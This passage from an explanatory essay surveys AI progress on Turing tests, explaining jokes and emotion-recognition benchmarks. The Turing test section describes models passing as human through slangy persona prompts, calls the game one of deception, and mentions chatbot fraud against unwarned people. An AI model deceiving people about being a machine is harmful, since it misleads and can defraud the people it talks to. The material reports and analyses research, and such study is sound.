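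Temtsin and colleagues blame the five-minute limit for earlier reports of a pass. Their data don't support this well, because the length of a game had no measurable effect on whether the interrogator was right. Their machine games lasted about fourteen minutes on average, and Jones and Bergen's models still passed at fifteen. The model and the prompt are more likely explanations for the different result. GPT-4-Turbo dates from 2023, and Temtsin and colleagues instructed it to answer in formal language, in no more than two sentences, with frequent grammatical mistakes. That is nearly the opposite of the slangy persona that worked for GPT-4.5. The result is good evidence about one model with one prompt, but the poor prompt makes it weak evidence about what language models could do.

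The need for a good prompt had seemed to be a limitation. Bergen said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models could appear human but were perhaps less able "to figure out what it would take". A Finnish experiment suggests that newer models can work this out themselves. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) gave ChatGPT 5.2 the same description of the game that the human players received and asked it to write its own role prompt. They added only an instruction to match the length of the human's answers.

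They expected the model to fail because it had seen far less Finnish than English in training, and everyday spoken Finnish differs a lot from the written language. The games had no time limit and lasted 30 to 100 minutes. In 36 final verdicts, the judges were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided 3 times. With so few games, their true accuracy could be anywhere from about 35% to 68%, so the experiment rules out reliable detection but not modest skill.

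The judges often assumed that colloquial Finnish must come from a person. Segersven and Henttonen scored each approach by subtracting wrong verdicts from right ones and dividing by the total, so 0 means no better than chance. Judging by language scored −0.35, which is worse than chance. Judging by memories, tastes and feelings scored 0.14, and probing for the known weaknesses of language models scored 0.29. In an earlier test among rock climbers, which the same paper cites, the model was fluent in climbing slang but unconvincing about fear and training.

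Matching a stranger's idea of a typical person is fairly easy, so Wellyanto and colleagues tried to imitate one particular person. They gave a language model ten years of one researcher's private messages and asked the researcher's friends and colleagues to pick out the real researcher. The judges chose the researcher over the model in 13 of 20 rounds. When the model competed against another friend who was also imitating the researcher, they chose the model in 7 of 10. With so few rounds, both results are too close to chance to show much more than that the task is no longer hopeless for a machine.

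Speech was still much harder in 2025. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Machine?*, recorded 28 people in short spoken conversations with nine voice systems and asked 397 listeners whether the second speaker was human. Across 2,968 judgments, listeners labeled the voice systems human 7% to 31% of the time, depending on the system, and labeled real people human 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese.

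The voice systems were close to human level at following a conversation and remembering what the other speaker had said. Listeners could recognize them by their regular rhythm, weak emotional expression and lack of breaths and "ums". Few people who imagined talking machines would have guessed that coherent speech would be easier to produce than natural hesitation. The listeners overheard the conversations and could not ask questions, which should have made detecting the machines harder. The systems are from 2025 and their weaknesses were mostly in producing sound, so the result may already be out of date.

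### Evidence that people miss

Interrogators may fail to tell a machine from a person because the two don't differ or because they overlook a difference. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, separated these possibilities in experiments with more than 3,800 human judges. People and GPT models answered questions about short stories involving deception, irony or misunderstanding. Judges then saw one answer from a person and one from a model and had to say which was which.

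The researchers first trained a simple statistical model on features such as length, punctuation and typing errors. It separated human answers from GPT-4's with 98% accuracy and from GPT-5's with 93%, so the texts still differed clearly, though less than before. People became much worse at picking the human answer. Their sensitivity, on a scale where 0 is guessing, fell from 1.10 with GPT-4 to 0.27 with GPT-5. GPT-5 scored 2.01 as a judge on the same task.

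These were single written answers with no persona to disguise them, so they are an easier case than a conversation. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) gave machines 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's transcripts to judge. The human interrogators had judged 55% of these pairs correctly, compared with 78% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 89% for GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI text.

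GPTZero works partly by measuring how predictable each word is to a language model, since models tend to choose probable words. Its accuracy changed little when the model being tested was told to act like a shy young person. Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy fell from 96% without this persona to 59% with it, and people's fell from 69% to 40%. The persona changed the impression the model made but left the statistical patterns in its writing largely intact. GPTZero did little better than chance against ELIZA, which is not a language model, while Claude Opus 4.6 identified ELIZA every time.

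Some of the machine judges' advantage may come from having seen text by the same models in training. The transcripts still contained enough evidence to identify most of the machines, and the people who held the conversations missed it. GPT-4.5 passed because of what people notice, so its pass is weak evidence that it would fool a better judge.

### Deception or gullibility

Marcus dismisses the test for this reason, calling it "a test of human gullibility, not a test of intelligence". He argues that ELIZA, Goostman and GPT-4.5 with its persona all exploited people's tendency to see intelligence in anything that copies human mannerisms. He also doubts that GPT-4.5 could fool a trained judge for hours, which nobody had tested. Without a persona, GPT-4.5 beat ELIZA by 36% to 23%, though Marcus claims it lost. GPT-4o, also without a persona, did lose to ELIZA, but by a margin small enough to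 be chance.

Jones and Bergen reply that tricks alone can't win a three-person game, because the machine has to seem more human than a real person answering at the same time. They are right that slang would not save a program that couldn't follow the conversation, but when both witnesses make sense, style can decide which one seems more human. Marcus has the better argument about intelligence. In Jones and Bergen's own results, GPT-4.5 scored 36% without the persona and 73% with it. The model had the same knowledge and ability to reason both times, so at least half of its final score had nothing to do with its intelligence.

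He is less convincing when he says the result hardly matters. Jones and Bergen also describe the test as a measure of substitutability, or whether a machine can stand in for a person without anyone noticing, and as a direct measure of deception. Jones told UC San Diego that for the models it is "a game about lying". Human gullibility doesn't weaken this reading, because someone who uses a chatbot for fraud needs to fool ordinary people, who have no training and, unlike the interrogators, no warning that they might be talking to a machine. For this purpose, a pass against untrained judges is close to what we want to measure, although frauds that run for weeks would need a longer test.

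The argument about substitutability is weaker for jobs. Five minutes of small talk is a small part of most work, and an employer who replaces a person with a machine rarely needs to hide it. Customers will knowingly use a program if it solves their problem. ELIZA's users confided in it knowing it was a machine, and by 2025 hundreds of millions of people were using chatbots they knew were machines.

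### What GPT-4.5 could do when it passed

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, could write essays and working code, translate between languages and answer questions on most subjects. It could do far more than any earlier program that had fooled judges. But it had these abilities before anyone gave it a Turing test, and older models that failed the test had them too.

OpenAI also had a better model than GPT-4.5 for difficult problems. By the company's figures at launch, GPT-4.5 solved 37% of the problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition, while o3-mini, a small reasoning model, solved 87%. On a set of real software bugs, GPT-4.5 scored 38% and o3-mini 61%. Marcus listed reasoning, planning and common sense as the main things AI still lacked. Reasoning models were already improving at mathematics and programming, which few interrogators had asked about.

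A machine that could pass the three-person test had probably existed for months before anyone checked, so the date of the pass was partly an accident. LLaMa-3.1-405B, which also passed, had been available since July 2024. Jones and Bergen had already given GPT-4 a similar persona, a terse young person who used slang and made spelling mistakes, in the experiment they published in May 2024.

For 75 years people had anticipated a machine passing the Turing test, and some had bet on the date, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor and users of the forecasting site Metaculus. The result prompted excited posts on social media, but the models were already on sale, so it brought no new abilities. OpenAI soon withdrew GPT-4.5, and Jones and Bergen had to use GPT-5 for their fifteen-minute games. GPT-5 was much more capable, yet interrogators chose it as the human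 in 59% of games, against 76% for GPT-4.5 in the shorter games with online participants.

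## Getting a joke

Newton Crosby told his robot a joke to see if it would laugh. AI researchers usually ask for more, because a machine like Nao can laugh without understanding the joke. They may ask a machine to recognise that a sentence is a joke, explain why a joke is funny, pick the funnier of two jokes, or write one. A person who can do one of these can usually at least attempt the others. Machines became able to do them at different times, and they are still much better at some than at others.

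### A president's foot on a scale

In August 2010 the photographer Pete Souza took a picture of Barack Obama in a locker room at the University of Texas. Obama's trip director, Marvin Nicholson, is weighing himself, and Obama, behind him, has put a toe on the scale (Eversberg, 2024, *Revisiting Karpathy's "State of Computer Vision and AI"*). Other people in the room are laughing.

Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student in computer vision, used this photograph as a test in *The state of Computer Vision and AI* (2012). He asked what a computer would need to know to understand the picture as a person does, and listed ten inferences.

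Several concern what is in the room. A viewer has to see a group of people, realise that three mirrors show some of them twice, and recognise Obama from a few pixels. The scale is almost invisible against the background, so the viewer has to infer it from the way Nicholson is standing. The viewer also has to work out that Obama's foot is on top of the scale, not just near it in the image.

The viewer also has to understand that a scale measures the force on it, so the push will make this one show too high a weight. Nicholson doesn't know this, because he can't see behind him and probably can't feel such a light push. People are self-conscious about their weight, so in a few seconds the reading will confuse him. The others are already laughing at that future confusion, so the viewer is reasoning about what they think about his thoughts. Karpathy called this "frighteningly meta". The prank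 is also a little funnier because a president is playing it.

Karpathy mistook the room for a hallway but still got the joke, so a machine shouldn't need a perfect description of the scene to pass the test.

Karpathy was gloomy about the prospects. In the main tests of computer vision at the time, a program chose a label for a whole image or drew boxes around the objects in it. He could not see how anyone would even collect the data from which a machine might learn how a scale works. He doubted that a clever learning algorithm and much more data from "images, video, maybe text" would be enough, and suspected that a machine might also need a body and years of experience interacting with the world. He concluded, "We are very, very far and this depresses me." On his website, he described the post as being for "those who like to think that AI is anywhere close".

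Karpathy's timing was unlucky, because nine days earlier researchers from Toronto had presented AlexNet, a neural network that made far fewer mistakes than its rivals on ImageNet, the labelling test he had used to show how narrow the field was. Its error rate was about 15% with five guesses per image. By 2014 the best networks had cut that to 6.7%. Karpathy competed against one of them himself and, after a lot of practice, made slightly fewer errors. But a better label for the Obama photograph would still have been something like "scale" or "suit", and the progress in labelling had not brought programs any closer to understanding the joke.

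### The whale on the TPU team

Machines learned to explain written jokes before they could explain jokes in pictures. In April 2022 Google announced PaLM, a language model with 540 billion adjustable weights. In *PaLM*, Chowdhery, Narang and colleagues (2022) gave the model two jokes with explanations, then asked it to explain others. They had written the jokes themselves, so explanations of them could not have been in the training data.

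In one joke, Google has hired an eloquent whale for its TPU team, and the whale has shown the team "how to communicate between two different pods". PaLM's explanation was that TPUs are chips Google uses for deep learning, and that a pod can be a group of TPUs or a group of whales. Its last part was that the whale can communicate between two groups of whales, but the speaker pretends it can do so between two groups of TPUs. That part is clumsy, but the explanation includes both the double meaning and the technical knowledge needed to see it.

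The researchers wrote the two examples before trying any jokes and did not change them afterwards. They also had PaLM choose the most probable word at each step. This gives only one answer to each prompt, so they could not pick the best of several explanations. They could still have chosen which jokes to print, and a handful of jokes is far too few to estimate a success rate. In an informal comparison the same month, OpenAI's GPT-3 gave reasonable explanations of some of the jokes but did worse than PaLM overall.

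Many people wouldn't have understood some of PaLM's jokes. One depended on "CL", short for "change list", Google's in-house term for a proposed change to its code. A person comparing the two models' answers didn't know the abbreviation and suspected that he had understood the joke less well than at least one of them. After someone explained it to him, he could think of three points the joke might have, and found none of them very funny. Even a fair examiner may therefore have trouble marking an explanation.

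PaLM could explain a pun about computer hardware, but it was much less impressive at arithmetic. It solved about 58% of the problems in GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, when researchers showed it eight worked examples first. Google compared this with an average of 60% for children aged 9 to 12. PaLM was almost the reverse of Data in *Star Trek*, who is excellent at arithmetic but struggles to understand jokes.

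This is less strange given PaLM's training data, which included a great many texts that used "pod" for whales, some that used it for computers, and many in which people explained jokes to one another. An explanation can also be useful even if it is slightly wrong, as the one about the whale was. But a word problem may take five steps, and an error in any of them makes the answer wrong. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will get all five right only 59% of the time. Much of the later improvement in arithmetic came from making long chains of steps more reliable.

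### Trying the photograph

On 6 May 2022, a month after PaLM, the DeepMind researcher Roman Ring posted a conversation in which he questioned Flamingo about Karpathy's photograph. Flamingo was a DeepMind model that could take in pictures as well as text. Karpathy called the demonstration "not exactly convincing, but cute", according to The Decoder's *Deepmind gives a taste of Google's possible answer to ChatGPT*. Flamingo had given some wrong or inexact answers, and Ring's questions had steered it strongly. Karpathy couldn't tell whether it had got the joke, but he thought it was "clearly on track to".

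His complaint about steering is a good one, because a question such as whether the man knows that someone's foot is on the scale already contains most of the joke. In Karpathy's original test, the viewer had to notice the foot, decide that it mattered and work out the rest without that help. In a fair test, the only question would be why the picture is funny.

Flamingo learned in almost the way that Karpathy had doubted would work. Azerbayev (2023), in *Flamingo*, a lecture at Yale that used Karpathy's photograph as its opening challenge, describes how DeepMind joined two networks that it had already trained. One of them had learned to match pictures with their captions. The other was Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights. DeepMind left both unchanged and trained only the parts that connected them:

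- The picture network turns an image into a large grid of numbers that describe its parts.
- A connecting network condenses the grid into a small, fixed set of numbers, so that a large image or a video does not overwhelm the language model.
- New layers inside the language model consult that set while the model predicts each word. At the start of training these layers have no effect, so Chinchilla works as it did before, and training gradually increases their influence.

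Flamingo was trained on web pages that mixed text and images, about 1.8 billion captioned pictures, and 27 million short captioned videos. The task was always to predict the text. Whatever Flamingo knew about how a scale works or about people worrying about their weight came mostly from Chinchilla, which had learned from text alone.

In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4 and showed it explaining several funny images. One shows a man ironing clothes on a board fixed to a moving taxi. Another shows chicken nuggets laid out like a map of the world, with a caption admiring the beauty of the Earth from space. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, listed both among the examples, along with some memes. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) also includes a phone with a bulky old monitor plug in its charging port. GPT-4 described each picture correctly and named the mismatch that made it funny.

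These jokes are easier than the one in Karpathy's photograph. A viewer can see that a taxi is an odd place to iron without working out what anyone in the picture doesn't know. OpenAI also chose the examples itself. At first, the only outside organisation with access to the image feature was Be My Eyes, and the feature's first practical use was in its app, which describes to blind people what is in front of their phone's camera.

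Karpathy, who was back at OpenAI by then, reportedly tried his own photograph on GPT-4. In *Can AI Truly Understand This Simple Image?*, a discussion on Physics Forums, contributors recalled him reporting that the model could explain why the picture was funny, but warning that the picture, or something derived from it, might have been in the training data. This evidence is second-hand and doesn't include the wording of his question or the model's answer.

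The warning matters more for this test than for most, because Karpathy's post contains both the photograph and a ten-point explanation of the joke, and it had been on the web for more than a decade. A model that recognised the picture could have repeated his explanation without making any of the inferences in it. The post was also public when DeepMind trained Flamingo, though Flamingo's mistakes suggest that it didn't benefit much. By 2023 the Obama photograph was a poor test of whether a machine could understand an unfamiliar visual joke.

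GPT-4 was much more capable than PaLM in other ways. It solved about 92% of the GSM8K problems and scored in around the top 10% of candidates on a simulated bar exam. Latent Space noted that it did surprisingly poorly on LeetCode programming puzzles, and OpenAI described it as "less capable than humans in many real-world scenarios".

### Cartoons and their captions

Single examples can't show how often a model gets a joke, so researchers turned to a large supply of difficult ones. Every week The New Yorker prints a cartoon without a caption and invites readers to supply one. The editors choose three finalists, and readers vote for the winner. In *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* (2023), Hessel, Marasović and colleagues built three tasks from 14 years of these contests. Robert Mankoff, a former cartoon editor of the magazine, co-wrote the paper.

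In the matching task, a model has to choose which of five captions belongs to a cartoon. Guessing would score 20%. GPT-4 scored 84.5% and people about 94%. But GPT-4 read descriptions of the cartoons instead of looking at them, and the people who wrote the descriptions had already picked out what was in each drawing and what was odd about it. The best models that worked from the pictures themselves scored about 30 points less than people, so in 2023 much of the difficulty was still in seeing the cartoon.

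A model can also match a caption to a cartoon without recognizing what makes it funny. If the cartoon shows a shark in an office, a caption about swimming is probably the right one. Explaining a joke is closer to what people mean by getting it. Readers preferred a person's explanations to GPT-4's in more than two-thirds of cases, even though GPT-4 again had a written description to work from.

By 2025 this gap was small enough that researchers wanted a harder benchmark. *Which LLMs Get the Joke?* (Narad, Suresh et al., 2025) introduced HumorBench, a set of about 300 cartoons with captions. For each one, experts listed the elements an explanation must mention, such as a cultural reference or a second meaning of a word. A model scores by including those elements, so a fluent explanation that misses the point gets no credit. This is a better measure than asking readers which explanation they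 prefer, because readers may reward good writing.

Narad and colleagues found that models that were better at science and mathematics were also better at explaining cartoons. This could be because bigger models do better at everything, but some of the models had received their extra training in reasoning only on scientific and mathematical problems, and they also did well on the cartoons. They had presumably learned about sharks, offices and dinner parties in pre-training, and the later training had improved how they used that knowledge.

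A difficult caption can be thought of as a puzzle. The reader notices that something doesn't fit, guesses at a connection, checks whether it explains both the drawing and the words, and drops it if it doesn't. People do this so quickly that it feels like the opposite of logic, and the writers of Data, the Star Trek android, treated it that way. In language models, getting a joke and reasoning logically seem to draw on much the same skill. But giving the models more time to think had mixed results, so a model that misses a reference may not find it by thinking for longer.

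Cartoon captions are only one kind of joke. Loakman, Thorne and Lin (2025), in *Comparing Apples to Oranges*, wrote explanations for 600 jokes of four kinds and compared eight models on them. Two of the kinds were puns. In one kind, a word has two meanings, as "pod" does in the joke about the whale. In the other, a word sounds like a different word, as in another of PaLM's jokes, where a researcher who restarts a neural network from 10,000 random seeds complains that "no good seed goes unpunished". The remaining two kinds were jokes from the internet and jokes about people and events in the news.

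None of the eight models could reliably explain all four kinds. Topical jokes require knowledge that a model may lack, because the event was obscure or happened after its training data ended. People who haven't followed the news will miss the same jokes, and nobody concludes that they have no sense of humour. Puns on sound are difficult because a language model receives text as numbered fragments of words, without sound, so it has to learn from indirect evidence that "seed" rhymes with "deed".

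Picking the funnier joke turned out to depend more on training than on general ability. In *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) began with models that chose the better of two New Yorker captions about 67% of the time, against 50% for guessing. They improved the cartoon descriptions, had a model write out why each caption might be funny, and trained it further on the public's ratings. Accuracy rose to 82.4%, matching human experts. Telling a model to adopt the tastes of a particular kind of reader made hardly any difference. Models had been able to explain captions for some time before they could predict this well which ones people liked.

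### Puns with the pun taken out

A model that explains a joke well may still be unable to tell when there is no joke. *Pun Unintended* (Zangari, Marcuzzo and colleagues, 2025) used an altered-item test, which changes a familiar question slightly to see whether a model still answers correctly. It replaced the key word in puns such as "Long fairy tales have a tendency to dragon", where "dragon" can also be heard as "drag on". With "prolong" in place of "dragon", the sentence has no second meaning, but models still tended to say that it contained a pun.

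Language models can mistake an ordinary sentence for a pun when it has the form of a familiar joke. "Old LLMs never die, they just lose their attention" is a pun because attention is also the name of a mechanism inside a language model. When researchers changed "attention" to "ukulele", one model still labeled the sentence a pun, and its explanation was that "ukulele" sounds a bit like "you-kill-LLM". On unfamiliar wordplay, the models' accuracy at telling puns from ordinary sentences could fall to 20%. Random guessing would be right half the time, so the form of the sentences was leading the models to the wrong answer.

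Jentzsch and Kersting had found a similar problem two years earlier in *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!* (2023). ChatGPT could explain real jokes well but would also invent explanations for jokes that made no sense. Researchers have found similar failures when they alter well-known puzzles about what people believe.

These results weaken the evidence from explanations, but less than *Pun Unintended* suggests with the phrase "illusion of humor understanding" in its subtitle. To explain the whale joke, PaLM had to find the two meanings of "pod", and a tendency to see puns everywhere would not have supplied them. But a test that uses only real jokes can't reveal that tendency. It also needs sentences that aren't funny, just as Jones and Bergen's Turing test needed ELIZA.

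All of these studies used models older than GPT-5, and the best models are now much more capable. If gains in reasoning still carry over to humour, as HumorBench suggests, today's best models should do considerably better on cartoons. It is less clear that they would do better on the altered puns, where the older models failed mainly because they agreed too readily that a joke was there.

### Making people laugh

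Programs could write passable jokes long before any could explain one. In the 1990s Kim Binsted and Graeme Ritchie at the University of Edinburgh built JAPE, which made riddles by fitting words from a dictionary into a small set of patterns. One was "What do you call a strange market? A bizarre bazaar." Binsted, Pain and Ritchie (1997) asked 120 children aged eight to eleven to rate JAPE's riddles alongside published ones. The children found JAPE's most comprehensible riddles about as funny as the published ones.

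Like the rule-based programs that could only write verse, JAPE could only produce punning riddles. Anyone who had said in 1990 that a machine would be intelligent once it could make a child laugh would have had to call JAPE intelligent in 1997, the year Deep Blue beat Kasparov.

Language models have a much wider range, but they don't always use it. Jentzsch and Kersting asked ChatGPT for a joke 1,008 times, and 25 jokes made up more than 90% of its answers. One was about a scarecrow who won an award for being outstanding in his field. A language model tends to produce probable text, and the most probable joke is one that many people have already told. Its answer to "tell me a joke" is therefore a poor guide to what it can write.

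With more specific instructions, ChatGPT did better. In *How funny is ChatGPT?*, Gorenz and Schwarz (2024) gave ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, and members of the public the same writing tasks, which included inventing new meanings for acronyms and writing humorous insults. In ratings by other people, ChatGPT was funnier than 63% to 87% of the human writers, depending on the task. In a second experiment, its satirical headlines got about the same ratings as those from The Onion, a professional humour publication.

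Most people aren't very funny when a researcher asks them to be, so a model can beat them without being very funny itself. Matching The Onion is harder, though its headlines are only a few words long. Models have done worse in comparisons with the best human work. *Humor in AI* (Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used more than 250 million ratings of New Yorker captions and found that GPT-4 and Claude wrote worse captions than the top contestants. *A Robot Walks into a Bar* (Mirowski, Love and colleagues, 2024) reports on workshops with twenty professional comedians who already used AI in their work. Most found the models' material bland, and one compared it to "cruise ship comedy material from the 1950s, but a bit less racist".

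An experiment with memes suggests how both sets of results can be true. *One Does Not Simply Meme Alone* (Wu, Weber and Müller, 2025) compared captions written by people, by a language model, and by people working with one. The model's memes were the funniest on average, but the funniest individual memes were mostly by people. A writer can do well on average just by never being terrible. Comedians, however, throw away most of what they write, so the quality of their best jokes matters most. A machine could also discard its weaker jokes if it could tell which ones were good, and the improvement in ranking captions suggests that it can learn to.

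People can also easily give a machine credit for a person's joke. One of the best-loved pieces of AI humour is a short story by GPT-3 about the supervisor of a bottomless pit, who leaves to supervise a regular pit and finds that it is bottomless. The software engineer Goedecke argues that the person who wrote the prompt had effectively supplied both the set-up and the punchline, while GPT-3 filled in the middle. He makes a good case about the pit story, but his broader claim that "AI models have never been funny" is too strong. ChatGPT's jokes amused the people who rated them for Gorenz and Schwarz, even though the raters didn't know which jokes were ChatGPT's.

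### How wrong Karpathy was

Karpathy was largely right about the difficulty. He said that the joke needed an enormous amount of ordinary knowledge, and no program with only a little knowledge has ever explained jokes of many kinds. Explaining unfamiliar jokes is therefore a better test than writing a poem or passing for human in a chat, both of which very limited programs have managed to some degree. But it mainly tests breadth of knowledge. PaLM had that breadth and was still about as good at arithmetic as a ten-year-old, so its explanation of the whale joke in 2022 did not show that it was ready to do a person's job.

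Karpathy was mostly wrong about how machines would come to explain jokes. DeepMind and OpenAI used something close to the approach he doubted, with more images, more text and a general learning algorithm, although they also needed new kinds of network and far more computing power than he had in 2012. None of the models that explained jokes had a body, though he had said only that a machine "may" need one. He was right that obtaining suitable data would be a central problem, but he overlooked how much of it people had already written down. By October 2025 he was describing language models as "ghosts or spirits" rather than animals, built by "imitation of humans and the data that they've put on the Internet" (Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, extract in Willison 2025).

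Karpathy's forecast of the date is harder to judge, because "very, very far" is vague. Flamingo's uneven attempt came nine and a half years later, and GPT-4 was released ten months after that. Ten years may seem very far to a doctoral student, but most readers of the post would probably have guessed longer. Karpathy estimated the distance from the number of kinds of knowledge that were missing, as if researchers would have to supply physics, mirrors, embarrassment and the status of presidents one at a time, but pre-training on text and images supplied a rough version of all of them together.

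## Reading emotions and other minds

Many people who could imagine a computer chatting or telling jokes still thought it would never have feelings. The linguist Geoff Nunberg described this view in WKAR's *Do Feelings Compute?*, a 2014 radio commentary made after the chatbot Eugene Goostman was said to have passed the Turing test. He argued that a computer seems human because of the emotions it displays, not its intellect. A computer scientist he knew wanted a machine that would react to a few clever lines of code with "Ooh, neat!" Nunberg thought a machine could learn to sound sad but would not feel sad. Many interrogators in Jones and Bergen's Turing test apparently shared his intuition, since they asked social or emotional questions in half of their games.

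Researchers have tested machines on naming emotions, predicting how people will react and responding helpfully, but they have no accepted test of whether a machine feels anything. It is easy to treat all four as one ability because they usually go together in people. Someone who is good with emotions can usually name the expression on a face, predict how a friend will take bad news, and say something that helps, and they also have feelings of their own.

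A questionnaire can't settle whether a language model feels anything, because the model's answers depend on how its developers trained it to describe itself. Williams and Rosman (2025), in *Heartificial Intelligence*, gave eleven language models the Toronto Empathy Questionnaire, on which people report how they react to other people's feelings. GPT-4o scored 14, while psychology undergraduates averaged between 44 and 45. Its developers could raise its score to 45 by training it to claim deep sympathy, whether or not it felt any.

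### Thirty-six pairs of eyes

The Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test consists of 36 black-and-white photographs of only the area around a person's eyes. The test-taker chooses which of four words best describes each person's state of mind. Akben, Gude and Ajjan (2025), in *Silicon Minds versus Human Hearts*, ran GPT-4o through the test 100 times and compared it with 17,680 people. GPT-4o averaged 90%, while the people averaged 71%. Only about one person in twenty scored as high as GPT-4o's average.

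The test dates from 2001, so GPT-4o could have seen the answers in training. Akben and colleagues also used a newer version, with colour photographs of a more racially diverse group. On this version, GPT-4o's score fell to 83% and people's fell to 62%. GPT-4o's drop was slightly smaller than people's, but it should have been much larger if GPT-4o had mainly been remembering answers.

People did better in groups. The researchers formed groups of 5 to 90 people and took each group's most common answer as its choice, then did the same with repeated runs of GPT-4o. On the original test, they estimated an accuracy of 99.8% for the human groups and 95.9% for the groups of GPT-4o runs. Groups help because people make different mistakes. If 55% of people choose the right word for a difficult photograph and the other 45% are split among three wrong ones, a large group will almost always choose the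 right word. GPT-4o tends to repeat its mistakes, so asking it 90 times doesn't help much.

The way psychologists made the answer key also gave the human groups an advantage. Simon Baron-Cohen and his colleagues took the photographs from magazines, so they couldn't know what the people in them had felt. They chose a word for each photograph and kept the item only if at least half of the people in a trial picked that word. A large group of people will therefore get nearly every item right almost by definition. A high score, by a person or a machine, shows agreement with most people about what a face expresses.

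GPT-4o's result also doesn't hold for language models in general. Williams and Rosman used a similar test with six basic emotions, on which Italian master's students averaged 67%. GPT-4o scored 83%, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored only 40%. Gemini 1.5 Pro recognised 81% of the angry eyes but 6% of the happy ones. All three models had perfect scores on written stories about misunderstandings, white lies and bluffs, so doing well on the stories didn't mean a model could read faces well.

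### Alfonso's supervisor

Most tests of emotional intelligence use written situations. In one item, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace. The test-taker has to say whether Alfonso is most likely to feel joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness, and the best answer is relief.

In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave five emotional intelligence tests to ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-o1, Copilot 365, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3. Each model took each test ten times, in December 2024 and January 2025. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for the people in the tests' original validation studies. Every model beat the human average on every test.

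| Test | Task | Source of the answer key | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEU | Say what someone feels, or what caused it | Appraisal theory, which links each emotion to how a person sees an event | 60% | 78% |
| GEMOK-Blends | Name the two emotions in a longer story | Patterns of cues from theory and experiments | 67% | 85% |
| STEM | Choose the best action for someone who is upset | Experts' judgement | 52% | 78% |
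| GECo Regulation | Choose helpful thoughts about your own situation | Research on helpful and harmful ways of coping | 56% | 86% |
| GECo Management | Deal with another person's emotion at work | Conflict-management theory | 45% | 75% |

The human averages are a fairly low standard, because they come mostly from students. Schlegel and colleagues gave the original tests, two of them shortened, to 467 British and American adults, who averaged 62%. Psychology students at the University of Sydney averaged 71% on STEU, the test with Alfonso in it. Williams and Rosman compared three leading models with those students, and only GPT-4o, at 80%, scored clearly higher.

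The answer keys are a bigger problem. In one item from GECo Management, a colleague you like is crying because he has just lost his job, and you have a meeting in ten minutes. You could listen until he calms down and risk being late, cancel the meeting and take him for coffee, promise to talk another day, bring him along to plan the handover, or cancel the meeting and start on the handover now. A kind and sensible person could defend at least two of these, but only one is scored as correct. The test bases its correct answers on a theory about which style of handling conflict suits which circumstances, and it makes each of five styles correct in four of the 20 items.

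Language models are trained on a great deal of psychology, so their answers may follow the theories behind the answer keys more closely than most people's do. Following those theories takes real knowledge about emotions, which would help someone who wants advice. But some of the 25-point gap may come from people losing marks for reasonable answers that the theories don't support. Memorised test items are a less likely explanation, because the models led by 18 points on the STEU, whose items are public, and by 30 on GECo Regulation, whose items are under copyright.

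Schlegel and colleagues also had ChatGPT-4 write new versions of all five tests, which the 467 adults took alongside the originals. Overall, people scored 62% on the originals and 63% on ChatGPT-4's versions, but scores on some tests differed widely, in both directions. They scored 69% on the original short version of STEM and 93% on ChatGPT-4's, which was much too easy. On GEMOK-Blends they scored 68% on the original and only 47% on the new version. ChatGPT-4 could write believable emotional situations, but it had little control over how hard they were.

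These tests are a poor measure of a strong model's general ability. ChatGPT-o1, a reasoning model, was far better at mathematics than ChatGPT-4 but scored only 84% to ChatGPT-4's 79%. The tests do separate weaker models. On STEU, where guessing gives about 20%, Williams and Rosman recorded 24% for TinyLlama 1.1B and 59% for Llama-2-13B.

### Finding something to say

A model that picks the right answer from a list may still respond badly to someone who is upset. Schlegel and her co-authors acknowledge this in *Can Large Language Models reason about emotions like humans?*, an article about their study. They point out that their tests use tidy written situations, while emotions in real conversation are often subtle and ambiguous. The tests also come from Australia and Switzerland, and behavior that is polite in one culture can be rude in another.

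Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, tested both abilities in the same models. They wrote 480 items in English and Chinese and gave them to nine models from 2025. Some items had a correct answer, such as which emotion a scene showed or how serious a mental health crisis was. For the others, each model wrote replies to someone describing an emotional situation, and judges compared the replies in pairs.

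GPT-5 had the second-highest score on the items with correct answers, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro, but in emotional conversation it came last of the nine models in Chinese and second to last in English. Kimi K2 scored lower than GPT-5 on those items, with 52% against 63% in Chinese and 47% against 54% in English. But when judges compared the two models' conversational replies, they preferred Kimi K2's 88.5% of the time in Chinese and 98.6% in English, leaving out draws.

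One example shows what the judges disliked. A woman described preparing a candlelit dinner for her wedding anniversary. Her husband came home late without a present, although he had remembered the birthday of a colleague's wife. Doubao, a Chinese model, described how it must have felt to force a smile through the meal and named the comparison with the colleague that was hurting her. GPT-5 briefly validated her feelings, then gave a structured list of options for talking to her husband.

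GPT-5 probably understood the situation. Its replies look like the result of training that rewards organised, practical help, and in English it ranked second at helping people manage their emotions, the conversational task where such help is most useful. Jones and Bergen's persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's success in the Turing test, so a short instruction to listen and not give advice might have changed GPT-5's ranking too. The experiment measured the models' default replies, which are what most users get, rather than the best they could give.

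All nine models had trouble with hidden emotions. In English, none scored above 39% on them, and GPT-5 scored 32%, compared with 60% for emotions in plain view. In one scene, a senior employee calls a junior colleague's proposal "immature" without explaining why, and the junior colleague asks, "So do you have any specific suggestions?" Most models chose "grievance" as the emotion, but the answer key lists "aversion/dissatisfaction". They mistook polite resistance for hurt feelings. The difference is real but subtle, and many people might also miss it. The scores compare the models with one another, but not with people.

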